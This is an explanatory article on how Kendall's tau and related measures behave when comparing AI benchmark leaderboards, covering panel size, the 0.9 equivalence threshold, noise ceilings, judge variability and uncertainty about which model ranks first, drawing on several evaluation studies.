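When a panel has n models and n is less than 2k, any two top-k lists must share at least 2k − n models. Top-five lists from a panel of eight therefore share at least two models, so they can't reach the maximum distance for disjoint lists.

Dividing by that maximum is harmless when the lists come from a large set. *A Unified Approach to Ranking in Probabilistic Databases* (2009) compared top-100 lists drawn from 100,000 records and divided the distance by k², the maximum for p = 0. Two lists at distance δ on this scale share at least a fraction 1 − √δ of their items, so lists at distance 0.09 share at least 70%. This follows from case 3, because the k − z unshared models on each list always add (k − z)² to the distance before division. Unrelated lists in that study would have shared 0.1 records on average, so any substantial overlap was informative.

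When two top-ten lists come from the same panel of 12 models, they must share at least eight models, so the largest possible distance is 64 + 2p, while the usual denominator is 100 + 90p. The normalised distance between unrelated boards averages 0.32 with p = 0 and 0.23 with p = 1/2. A reader who knows that 0 means identical and 1 means disjoint would probably mistake 0.23 for close agreement.

One way to avoid this is to divide the distance by its chance level and subtract the result from 1. Ordinary tau already has this form, because tau = 1 − D/(half the number of pairs) and, on average, half of all pairs are discordant by chance. For the example boards, the same correction gives 1 − 5/8.64 = 0.42 with p = 0 and 1 − 6/9.93 = 0.40 with p = 1/2. The chance level of the corrected values is 0 on a panel of any size, and here they hardly depend on p.

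### Six models and two groups of annotators

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested whether a leaderboard depends on who judges the models' answers, and found a perfect tau that meant much less than it seemed to. The main data came from MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, so a majority verdict often depends on a rule for breaking ties. Jha avoided such rules by keeping only the 2,885 items on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowd workers and the experts gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, counting a tie as a verdict, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet both groups' verdicts ranked the six models in the same order, with a tau of 1.00.

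The same pattern appeared in a second dataset of 246 items from MT-Bench. The benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of the items, and tau was again 1.00 for a different set of six models.

A model's place on such a board depends on its average over many comparisons, so individual reversals can largely cancel out. Jha tested how stable the result was by resampling the items with replacement and recomputing both rankings each time. The interval for tau was 0.867 to 1 on MultiPref and 0.733 to 1 on MT-Bench. With 15 pairs of models, the lower ends correspond to one and two reversed pairs, respectively. At least one model changed places in 28% of the MultiPref resamples.

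The coarseness of tau also affected the study's stopping rule. Jha had planned to report a null result and stop if both tau and the lower end of its interval were above 0.9. With six models and no ties, the only value above 0.9 is 1, so the rule required an interval with no reversals.

Jha then estimated how the same disagreement would affect a longer leaderboard. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points (standard deviation 1.9). The difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and two neighbours swap places when the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. The six models spanned about 20 points, with gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. The pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping but did not.

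For the estimate, Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the same range. The last column of the table shows the average tau under the same assumptions.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Probability that at least one model is displaced | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 | 0.86 |

The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent across models, roughly normal, and as large on a long leaderboard as on a short one. Jha acknowledges that six models are too few to test these assumptions properly, but is more confident because the calculation and the resampling both gave 28% for six models.

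That match is weaker support than it seems. The calculation incorrectly spaces the six models 4 points apart. With the real gaps, the same method gives a probability of about 0.6. It could hardly be as low as 0.28, since one pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. The resampling also measures something different, because it varies the items but keeps the two pools' actual judgments, while the calculation assumes a new set of shifts. Crowding makes displacement likely whether or not the two results match, but the exact probabilities depend on the assumptions.

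The probability of displacement is also a strict measure for a long leaderboard. The 20-model leaderboard has a 0.9997 probability of changing, but its average tau of 0.86 means that only about 7% of its pairs are reversed on average. Both that probability and the perfect tau on six models depend heavily on the number of models.

Jha warns that individual judgments may not be interchangeable even when the leaderboard is stable. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts' majority. An AI judge's measured agreement with humans therefore depends on which group it is compared with, even when both groups would produce the same leaderboard.

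### Three models at hundreds of stations

Having only a few models to compare is less of a problem when a study can repeat the comparison many times. In *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, Monahan and da Silva (2026) ranked three methods for forecasting levels of coarse dust particles in the air at 425 stations in Europe and 365 in the United States. The methods were persistence (which assumes that pollution stays as it is), SARIMA (a standard statistical model) and XGBoost (a machine-learning method based on decision trees).

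Monahan and da Silva ranked the methods under two evaluation protocols. One fits each model once on the earlier part of the data, and the other refits it every month as new data arrive. Both score forecasts for the same dates, one to seven days ahead. At each station, they computed 1 − tau between the two rankings for each of the seven forecast lengths and averaged the results. A value of 0 means the rankings are identical, and 1 is the average for unrelated rankings.

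With three models, reversing one pair changes 1 − tau by 0.667. Averaging over seven forecast lengths reduces the smallest step to 0.095, because each station then contributes 21 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because the same three models appear throughout. The study's estimated power to detect a difference of one step was only 0.22.

The average score was 0.801 in Europe and 0.772 in the United States, so the protocols ordered about 40% of pairs differently. The best model changed for most forecast lengths at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. A score of 0 requires all 21 pairs to agree, so it is not very striking that the score was above 0 at 420 of the 425 European stations.

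To interpret the averages, Monahan and da Silva also varied minor settings within each protocol. In Europe, moving the end of the training period by one or three months gave an average of 0.072, and moving the refitting dates by 15 days gave 0.230. The difference between the protocols was therefore at least three times as large as the effect of these routine choices. The comparison works only if both runs forecast the same dates. An earlier version of the refitting test did not ensure this and gave an average of 0.721, which would have hidden most of the difference between the protocols.

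The researchers started with three models, partly because they expected more candidates to make tau harder to interpret. They then repeated the study with nine models, which changed the results for Europe.

| | Three models | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 1 − tau between protocols | 0.801 | 0.540 |
| Average tau | 0.199 | 0.460 |
| Stations where the best model changed | 35.3% | 60.2% |

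Tau rose even though the choice of winner became much less stable. Some of the nine models were reliably weak and others reliably strong, so many pairs kept their order, while the gap between the contenders for first place narrowed. Adding models lets tau take more distinct values, but it doesn't make tau better at showing whether the winner is stable.

Monahan and da Silva chose Kendall's tau to count reversals between short, complete rankings. They objected that Spearman's rho treats ranks as scores, though they expected it to lead to similar conclusions. With three models the choice makes very little difference, because each of tau's four possible values corresponds to a different value of rho (1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1).

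They rejected rank-biased overlap because it is meant for long, incomplete lists and needs a persistence parameter that they had no basis for setting. The three-model case supports this decision. With a persistence of 0.9, even a complete reversal has a rank-biased overlap of 0.855, because the two lists contain the same models once the comparison reaches third place. The drawback of tau is that it equals 0.333 whether the top two models swap places or the bottom two do, so they were right to report changes of winner separately.

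### Getting more out of a small panel

With few models, a computer can calculate exactly what chance would produce instead of approximating it. It goes through every ordering of one leaderboard and counts how many agree with the other leaderboard at least as well as the real ordering does. Checking all 40,320 orderings of eight models takes moments.

Enumerating the orderings also works when models are tied. The exact test in SciPy's Kendall's tau function works only without ties, so *resampling tutorial 2c*, a notebook on SciPy's resampling tools, computes the coefficient for every ordering instead. If board two ties B and E for second place, tau-b is 0.691, and 1.0% of the orderings give that value or higher.

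According to the notebook, SciPy's permutation test draws 9,999 random rearrangements by default, which gives only an approximate p-value for five items. With no limit on the number of rearrangements, the test shuffles both lists and computes the exact p-value from 14,400 combinations. Holding one list fixed gives the same p-value from 120 orderings.

The same enumeration can give a chance level for any other measure, including the top-k Kendall distance and the weighted coefficients, some of which have no known formula for that level.

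A second check is to leave out one model at a time and recompute tau. If the omitted model belongs to d of the D discordant pairs, D − d remain among the other n − 1 models. For the two example boards, tau ranges from 0.524 when A, G or H is omitted to 0.810 when E is omitted. Omitting a model that belongs to no discordant pair lowers tau, because only concordant pairs are removed and the discordant pairs become a larger share of the rest.

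On the board where A falls to sixth, leaving out A raises tau from 0.643 to 1, so A accounts for the whole disagreement there. No single omission brings the two example boards into full agreement. Someone trying to explain the disagreement should investigate A in the first case and look for something that affects several models in the second. The range shows how much tau depends on each model already on the panel. It is not a confidence interval, and it doesn't show how untested models would change tau.

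The simplest remedy is to list the reversed pairs. For five models, "only the second and third models changed places" is more informative than "tau = 0.8" and takes little longer to read. On the example boards, all five reversed pairs contain E or F, so the list shows that these two rose past models previously ahead of them. Even with ten models, a tau of 0.511 means only 11 reversed pairs. Including each pair's score gap on both boards lets readers distinguish a swap between models 0.8 points apart, like the closest pair in Jha's data, from one between models 11 points apart.

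## How the choice of models and thresholds decides what counts as agreement

Adding weak models to a comparison raises tau even if the order of the strong models doesn't change. On the two example boards, all five discordant pairs are among models A to F. G and H are in the last two places, in the same order, on both boards, so they add only concordant pairs. The table keeps the five discordant pairs and varies the number of weak models that both boards put last in the same order.

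| Models | Pairs | Kendall's tau | Vigna's weighted tau | Normalised top-4 distance, p = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 0.333 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.643 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.778 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| 15 | 105 | 0.905 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.947 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The first row looks like weak agreement and the last like near-perfect agreement, yet E replaces B in second place in both. Even Vigna's weighted tau, which gives the top ranks more weight, rises almost as much as plain tau.

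The top-k Kendall distance stays at 5 because the added models are in neither top four. Rank-biased overlap doesn't change either. But the distance expected between unrelated boards grows with the number of models, so correcting the top-k distance for chance makes the result depend on the number of models again. The corrected value is 0.23 with six models, 0.42 with eight and 0.61 with 20.

### Where the 0.9 threshold came from

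The convention that a tau of 0.9 makes two rankings equivalent comes from work by Ellen Voorhees at NIST, the US agency that runs TREC. People often disagree about which documents are relevant to a query, so Voorhees ranked the same search systems using different people's judgments. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (Urbano, Marrero and colleagues, 2012) reports that tau between these rankings ranged from 0.841 to 0.996. TREC's *Consistency*, a presentation slide, gives the average as 0.938, which means that about 3% of pairs were reversed. The slide also reports similar results for other queries, scoring measures and types of assessor.

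*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises Voorhees's argument that evaluation methods reaching a correlation of 0.9 should count as equivalent, because rankings from different human assessors generally correlate above 0.9 and no comparison can be more precise than that. According to Ferro's *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?* (2017), Voorhees also took a tau below 0.8 as a sign of noticeable changes, and later authors adopted both numbers as standard thresholds.

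This rule is sensible for the systems that Voorhees ranked, because a new method passes only if it changes the ranking no more than a change of human judge would. But tau depends on the systems as well as the judges, so the same two judges would produce a different value on a panel with more or fewer weak systems. Even in the original data, some pairs of human judgments fall below 0.9, the lowest at 0.841.

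The threshold is still in use. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* tested whether an AI model called Jev could replace the existing relevance judgments on two document collections. Jev's grades matched the existing ones for only 55% of query-document pairs in one collection and 65% in the other. The rankings of search systems from the two sets of judgments were much closer, with tau between 0.90 and 0.93 on panels of 15 and 16 systems, and the paper concludes that they are equivalent by Voorhees's criterion.

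Some of the top-ranked systems changed places under one of the two scoring measures, which depends only on the rank of the first relevant document. Tau on the panel of 15 was 0.90, which corresponds to five reversed pairs, as in the table's row for 15 models. A sixth reversal anywhere in the ranking would have lowered tau to 0.886 and changed the verdict.

### A wide range of ability raises tau

Search researchers Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) found in *Problems with Kendall's Tau* that decisions based on such thresholds were less reliable than people had assumed. Part of the reason, given in a passage that Ferro quotes, is that tau tends to be higher when the systems' scores cover a wide range than a narrow one.

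A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each board's score for a model is the model's general ability plus a deviation specific to that board, which includes both random noise and any special skill the board tests. If abilities and deviations are normally distributed, tau follows from the ordinary (Pearson) correlation r between the two sets of scores:

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

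The next table varies only the spread of ability on the panel, measured as a multiple of the spread of the boards' own deviations.

| Spread of ability | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 4.5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The boards are equally good tests in every row. On a panel where abilities vary nine times as much as the deviations, they meet the standard for equivalence. If the spread of ability is halved, they only just avoid "noticeable changes". Real scores are rarely normal, so the exact values will differ, but a panel of similar models should lower tau under any realistic assumptions.

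Real search systems show the same pattern. *Cheap IR Evaluation (2020)*, a study of evaluation with fewer queries, found higher correlations when it ranked all systems than when it ranked only the best 75%, and describes the top systems as the harder setting. In *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, dropping the weakest 15 of 75 systems lowered tau between the human ranking and the ranking from the AI judge, UMBRELA, only from 0.89 to 0.84. But tau was 0.51 among the top 20 systems by human judgment and 0.56 among the top 15.

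An overall tau of 0.89 across 75 systems means that the AI judge and the humans order about 150 of the 2,775 pairs differently. Roughly 1,000 pairs include at least one of the weakest 15 systems, and only 1 or 2% of those are reversed. Pairs within the top 20 make up 7% of all pairs but about 30% of the reversals. The AI judge's first choice was fifth by human judgment, and the humans' first choice was sixth on the AI judge's list. The overall tau doesn't show this disagreement near the top, though some of it may be noise because people judged only 27 queries.

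To test whether removing weak systems changes what researchers conclude, Ferro built search systems from many combinations of standard components, ran them on seven TREC collections, and ranked them by eight scoring measures. Dropping the weak systems changed the correlations between measures, but it didn't substantially change which measures agreed more and which less.

This is good evidence that tau can compare several methods on the same panel, because weak systems inflate all the values together. But it doesn't justify using a fixed threshold. If weak systems raise every correlation by 0.1, the correlations stay in the same order, but more of them pass 0.9.

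### Why rejecting "no relation" proves little

Carterette (2009), in *On rank correlation and the distance between rankings*, argues that testing tau against unrelated orderings is the wrong test for ranked systems, because the systems are related to one another in ways that practically guarantee a positive and significant tau, whatever the connection between the two evaluations.

Suppose a panel has ten versions of a strong model and ten of a weak one. Both leaderboards rank every strong version above every weak version, but order the versions within each group at random. Of the 190 pairs, the 100 that match a strong version with a weak one are all concordant. The other 90 agree half the time, so tau averages 100/190, or 0.53. That is more than three standard deviations above the average for unrelated orderings, and the usual test at the 5% level would give a significant result about 99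 times in 100.

The boards agree only that one model is stronger than the other. All 100 concordant pairs reflect this one fact, but the test treats the 20 versions as independent evidence. Even if one board completely reversed the other's order within both groups, tau would still be positive, at 0.05.

With more groups, tau can reach the equivalence threshold in the same way. If two boards of 100 models place each model in the same tenth of the ranking, but order the models within each tenth at random, tau averages 0.91. Using either board to choose the best model is then no better than picking one of the top ten at random.

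Real evaluations can reach a fairly high tau by correctly ordering only the easy pairs. *When Rank Order Isn't Enough* (Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) tested every pair of systems in 11 TREC collections and found no significant difference for 22 to 37% of them. An evaluation that ordered those pairs at random and all the others correctly would have an average tau of about 0.63 to 0.78. Ferro also reports an earlier finding that correlations reached 0.4 to 0.5 even when researchers assigned relevance to the retrieved documents at random.

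The extended example boards rank 20 models and have five discordant pairs, all among the first six models. Unrelated orderings of 20 models have five or fewer discordant pairs less than once in ten trillion tries, but unrelated orderings of six models do 23% of the time. The very small p-value for the full boards therefore makes it almost certain that they are related, but there is little evidence that they agree about the leaders.

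Carterette proposed a different distance between rankings, which accounts for how the systems' scores vary together across a sample of queries. The reason, according to a passage Ferro quotes, is that the uncertainty of interest lies in the queries, so researchers should ask whether the two rankings would still correlate as strongly on a different set of queries. For an AI benchmark, the equivalent is a new set of questions for the same models.

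As Kutlu and colleagues describe it, the distance treats one ranking as true and penalizes the other more heavily for reversing two systems that are far apart. It also adds a penalty when the other ranking separates systems that are nearly equal in the true one. A distance of 0 is best, but the lack of an upper limit makes the number hard to interpret, so Carterette supplies a significance test with it. The test assesses whether the alternative ranking is plausible given the measured scores, rather than whether the two rankings are unrelated.

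This answers the objection to the usual test, but it needs each system's score on every query, and a published leaderboard with one number per model doesn't provide that. A rough substitute is to group comparable models in advance, for example by size or release date, and reshuffle only within the groups to estimate what chance would produce. Choosing the groups after seeing where the boards disagree would bias the test, and singling out the first six models above has the same weakness.

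### BenchBench and the choice of models

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of these effects for language models, and it introduced the BenchBench tool. Developers of new benchmarks often cite a correlation with an established benchmark as evidence that theirs works. Perlitz and colleagues analysed more than 50 benchmarks, including Chatbot Arena, coding tests and multiple-choice exams, to find out how much that correlation depends on choices made in the comparison.

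Kendall's tau between two leaderboards depends heavily on which models are compared, so a benchmark's developers could report very different values without miscalculating. For example, tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 with different selections of models. At 0.65, the two leaderboards rank about one pair of models in six in opposite order, compared with one in 200 at 0.99.

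Some of this variation comes from using few models, but closeness in ability also matters. Perlitz and colleagues compared random panels with panels of models that held adjacent ranks, such as third to seventh. The adjacent panels had lower correlations, and the difference was largest for the smallest panels. Both kinds of panel had the same number of models, so the number of possible tau values can't explain the gap. The gap would arise if the models in adjacent panels were so close in ability that each benchmark's own deviations determined their order.

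Agreement also depends on which part of the leaderboard is compared. It fell substantially as the panel narrowed to the top 15, ten and five models, and the top three were almost never the same across benchmarks. Benchmarks can therefore correlate highly over a broad panel even if each would lead to a different choice of model.

The choice of correlation coefficient also affects whether two benchmarks count as agreeing. Pearson correlations between benchmarks were consistently about 0.21 higher than tau, yet researchers have sometimes applied the same threshold to both. Most of that gap is probably a difference of scale. Under the normal model above, a Pearson correlation between 0.6 and 0.9 exceeds the corresponding tau by 0.19 to 0.21. An earlier study of benchmarks set its threshold for high agreement at a tau of 0.7, which corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.89. Applying a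 threshold of 0.7 to Pearson correlations instead would mean accepting a tau as low as about 0.49, with a quarter of all pairs reversed.

Perlitz and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Compare a new benchmark with an aggregate of all suitable benchmarks, which ranks models by their average win rate against other models. A single reference can mislead. AlpacaEval, for example, agreed well with Chatbot Arena but only moderately with MT-Bench, although all three are supposed to measure similar abilities.
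- Use at least ten models, picked at random from the whole range of sizes, designs and training methods.
- Report agreement at several granularities, such as groups of five, ten and 20 models with adjacent ranks.
- Replace the fixed threshold with one based on how well other benchmarks agree with the same reference.

The correlation's standard deviation across analyses was 0.31 with arbitrary choices of models and thresholds, and 0.10 with the recommended ones. The recommended choices make the result much more repeatable, but this does not show that it is closer to what a reader wants to know. Selecting models at random from the whole range makes tau steadier partly by including many pairs that are easy to rank, which also make it higher. For someone choosing among the leading models, an unstable 0.4 over the top ten is more useful than a stable 0.9 over the full range. It is therefore a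 mistake to use random panels without also following the recommendation to report several granularities.

The data end in January 2024, so the specific correlations are weak evidence about the models that top leaderboards now. But much of their dependence on the panel of models should carry over, because it follows from how tau counts pairs.

### A threshold taken from other benchmarks

One alternative to a fixed threshold is to first calculate how well each of many existing benchmarks agrees with the reference. A new benchmark's z-score is its own agreement with the reference minus their average, divided by their standard deviation. The new benchmark counts as agreeing if its z-score is above a chosen cut-off.

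Suppose that, over a broad panel of models, existing benchmarks have an average tau of 0.80 with the reference and a standard deviation of 0.05. A new benchmark with a tau of 0.75 would have a z-score of −1. Over the top ten models, the average might be 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.10, so a tau of 0.40 would have a z-score of 1. The lower tau is the better result because the top ten models are harder to rank. A z-score is a fair comparison only if every benchmark is scored on the same models, or at least on panels of similar difficulty. Otherwise a benchmark could improve its z-score by including more weak models.

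Agreement with existing benchmarks can be misleading because they may share faults. If most of them reward long answers, for example, a new benchmark that does the same will agree with them, and one that doesn't will look like an outlier. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces their individual errors but doesn't remove the errors they share.

To roughly estimate the size of the problem with the normal model, we can assume that general ability has a variance of 1 across the models, the common fault 0.5, and each benchmark's own error 0.2. We also assume that these are all independent, and that the reference averages enough faulty benchmarks for their own errors to cancel out.

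| New benchmark | Tau with the reference | Tau with true ability |
|---|---|---|
| Has the common fault | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Does not have it | 0.54 | 0.73 |

The better benchmark fails the comparison by a wide margin. Adding more benchmarks with the same fault to the reference would not help, and could push an independent benchmark further below the cut-off, because near-copies raise the average agreement and narrow its spread.

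AI judges can share a fault with the systems they grade, as has happened in search evaluation. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* describes a system that used GPT-4o's relevance judgments to order its results. The AI judge ranked it fifth, while human judges ranked it 28th. In the paper's simulation, every system used UMBRELA's judgments as its final ranking step. Tau between the human and UMBRELA rankings fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and was −0.40 among the top five. UMBRELA scored 12 systems above 0.95, but human judges scored them between 0.68 and 0.72. If the reference consisted only of AI judges with similar preferences, their agreement with one another would probably not reveal any of this.

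Perlitz and colleagues recognise part of the difficulty. They warn that two benchmarks can agree merely because strong models are strong at many tasks, so high agreement doesn't mean the benchmarks measure the same quality. They also point out that careful construction by experts may be better evidence for a benchmark than its agreement with others, especially if it tests something new, in which case its developers may want low agreement.

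A relative threshold is still better than a threshold of 0.9 for judging whether a benchmark orders these models about as other benchmarks do. It can't show whether those other benchmarks are right. That takes evidence from outside the group, such as human judgments on a sample of the tasks or results from the work someone is choosing a model for. If such evidence supports the outlier's ordering, its low z-score is a reason to doubt the reference.

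## Telling a real change of order from measurement noise

Except for Carterette's distance, the measures described so far do not depend on how far apart two models' scores are. A new set of questions could easily reverse two models that are 0.1 points apart but would hardly ever reverse two that are 10 points apart. Part of the distance between two leaderboards is therefore noise that would be there even if both used the same regime.

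Measurement noise alone can make two benchmark runs rank closely matched models differently. Suppose eight models have true accuracies from 67% to 74%, one point apart, and each run tests them all on the same 500 questions, drawn from a large pool. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Models tend to miss the same hard questions, and if their results have a correlation of 0.5, the noise in the gap between two models also has a standard deviation of about 2 points. A run puts two neighbours in the right order 69% of the time, so two runs with different questions disagree about their order with a probability of 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 43%. The probability of disagreement falls to 12% for models three points apart and is close to zero for the first and last models.

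If q is the probability that one run orders a pair correctly, the expected tau between two runs is the average of (2q − 1)² over all pairs. For these eight models, the expected tau is 0.61.

| Questions per run | Gap between neighbours | Average tau between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 point | 0.46 |
| 500 | 1 point | 0.61 |
| 2,000 | 1 point | 0.85 |
| 500 | 5 points | 0.99 |

The two example boards have a tau of 0.643. If their models were one point apart and each board used 500 questions, that tau would be no worse than one benchmark's agreement with itself, so it would give no reason to think the regimes differ. If the models were five points apart, the same tau would be strong evidence of a real difference.

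### The noise ceiling

A regime's noise ceiling is the agreement it reaches with a repeat of itself. When two regimes have the same questions but differ in, say, their prompts or judges, the existing results are enough to estimate it:

1. Split the questions at random into two halves, with the same split for every model.
2. Rank the models under regime one on each half separately, and compute tau between the two rankings. Do the same for regime two.
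3. Compute tau between regime one's ranking on the first half and regime two's ranking on the second half.
4. Repeat this for several hundred random splits and average each of the three values.

The first two averages are the ceilings, and the third is the agreement between the regimes. All three come from half the questions, so they can be compared with each other but not with a tau from the full boards. In the example with 500 questions, splitting would give a ceiling of 0.46, although two full runs would have a tau of 0.61. Comparing that 0.46 with a full-size tau between regimes would make the regimes look more alike than they are.

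Two regimes can have different ceilings, for example because one has more questions. If their noise is independent, each pair contributes (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1) to the expected tau between them, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives a limit:

average tau between the regimes ≤ √(ceiling of regime one × ceiling of regime two)

The limit for the versions with 500 and 2,000 questions is √(0.61 × 0.85), or 0.72. The expected tau between them is 0.71, which is higher than the shorter version's ceiling of 0.61. A noisy regime can therefore agree better with a precise one than with a repeat of itself. The limit doesn't hold if the regimes share their noise, as two judges do when they grade the same answers to the same questions. This is why step 3 uses different halves.

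Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, apply the same idea to question sets of very different sizes. Their tool searches more than 20 benchmark suites for questions that match a described use, such as writing programs. They tested whether these questions rank eight models in the same order as an existing benchmark for that use. Because a small set of questions would give a low tau in any case, they matched the sample sizes and averaged two values over 50 random trials. The first is tau between the ranking from the retrieved questions and the ranking from an equally large sample of the benchmark. The second, which they call the ceiling, is tau between the rankings from a sample of that size and from the full benchmark. The rank divergence is the ceiling minus the first value.

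The analysis covered only uses for which human annotators had found the retrieved questions at least partly relevant. The divergence was small for some uses and large for others, and sometimes the ranking was inverted. On questions about Hinduism, models at the top of a multiple-choice test could fall almost to the bottom on text-completion items.

Matching the sample sizes removes most of the problem, but this ceiling is still somewhat too high because only one of its two rankings comes from a small sample, while both rankings in the other comparison may. In the eight-model example, the ranking from a run of 500 questions has an average tau of 0.75 with the true order but only 0.61 with the ranking from another run. The procedure could therefore produce a divergence of more than 0.1 between two sets of questions that measure the same thing. The sample is also part of the full benchmark,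 which raises the ceiling further when the benchmark is small. As a check, an appendix to the paper gives the agreement between two samples of equal size, which is the fairer ceiling.

### Which part of the regime to repeat

A repeat can use new questions, new answers from the models or new verdicts from the judge, and each kind of repeat has its own ceiling. *Pinned and Still Unstable* repeated only the verdicts, having four AI judges grade the same answers from ten models ten times at temperature zero. The table gives the results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena users.

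| Judge | Chance that a verdict differs between two runs | Average tau-b between two runs | Chance that the top five differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 0.96 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.98 | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 0.90 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 0.92 | 53% |

These percentages count changes in which models are in the top five, not changes in their order. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three also changed in 51 to 62% of the pairs of runs, depending on how one breaks a tie at the cut-off. The first-place model never changed under any judge.

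Most of the changed verdicts cancel out over 500 prompts, so tau-b stays high. Whether the top five stay the same depends more on the score gap between fifth and sixth place than on how noisy the judge is. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely changed a verdict, but it had two models almost tied for fifth place, so a few changes were enough to swap them. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdicts far more often but kept the same top five in all ten runs.

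The judges differ by much more than their own noise. Tau between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.42, while the ceiling is √(0.96 × 0.92) = 0.94. Some of the difference may come from how each judge treated long answers, which the study cut off at 2,048 tokens.

A ranking can also depend on the choice of prompts, which repeating the verdicts doesn't measure. The study therefore resampled the prompts, drew one of the ten verdicts for each, and checked whether neighbouring models kept their order. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, six of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard kept their order in fewer than 95% of the resamples. The count was still six after averaging out the judge's noise, but fell to three when the prompts were fixed and only the verdicts varied. The choice of prompts was the larger source of noise, so a ceiling of 0.96 from rerunning the judge would be much too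 high for comparing leaderboards with different prompts.

When a test covers many subjects, questions may not be the right unit to resample either. Neuhof and Benjamini, in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, found that model rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, vary substantially between subjects. Resampling questions within subjects estimates how the ranking would change with more questions of the same kind. Generalising to other subjects requires resampling whole subjects, which will usually give a lower ceiling.

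### How uncertain first place is

The highest score on a leaderboard probably reflects some luck as well as ability. An ordinary confidence interval for that score doesn't account for this, because it assumes the model was chosen before the scores were known.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) resampled prompts in data calibrated to six tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking of openly available models. The reported winner was truly the best model in only 0 to 58% of cases, depending on the task. The paper proposes replacing the single winner with a set that contains the best model at least 95% of the time. The method, multiple comparisons with the best, resamples the prompts for all the models together and corrects for the number of comparisons. The sets contained 8 to 35 models.

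A set of 35 models means that the data can't rule out any of them as the best, though they may not all be equally good. More prompts would shrink the set. A low chance of having found the best model can matter less when the leaders are within a fraction of a point of one another, because the model chosen instead is nearly as good.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the winner's score overstates its ability and gives a range of plausible ranks for every model. The method resamples the tasks for all models together, drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software problems, each resample has 268. The ordinary bootstrap, which would draw 500, is unreliable when models are tied in true ability because it treats chance gaps between their scores as real. In smaller resamples the noise is large relative to those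 gaps, so tied models change places about as often as they should.

For the top model in each resample, the difference is its score in the resample minus its score on the full benchmark. The average difference, multiplied by √(268/500) to match the size of the full benchmark, is the correction for first place. Other places have their own corrections.

On SWE-bench Verified, which has 173 entries, the correction lowered the score of the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The third entry fell from 78.8% to 78.2%, so its gap to the leaders shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

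The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third entry in 26.4%. The 80% interval for a leader's resampled rank runs from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues group consecutive models into a tier if all their intervals share a rank, which puts 13 models in the leading tier. With 99% intervals, the leading tier would have 29 models. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The leading tier had more than one model in 12 of those benchmarks.

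Xu and colleagues tested the corrections by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The corrections reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The rank intervals have weaker support. Xu and colleagues scale the score corrections back to the size of the full benchmark but do not rescale the intervals, so the intervals reflect the noise of a 268-task benchmark, which is about 1.4 times that of the full one. The intervals are probably too wide for models with real differences in ability, but they leave out the noise from generating new answers or rerunning a judge.

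### Leaderboards made from votes

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions, but its votes can be resampled instead. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an AI model's chance of beating an opponent depends on the difference between their ratings.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard based on votes. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recomputed the ratings exactly. Removing two of 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, changed the leader from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. In both votes, one of these two models had lost to a much weaker opponent, ranked 43rd or 45th. Removing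 three votes changed which models were in the top five.

MT-Bench was much more robust. Its human ratings came from experts and covered 80 carefully written questions. Its leader changed only after 92 of the 3,355 votes (2.74%) were removed.

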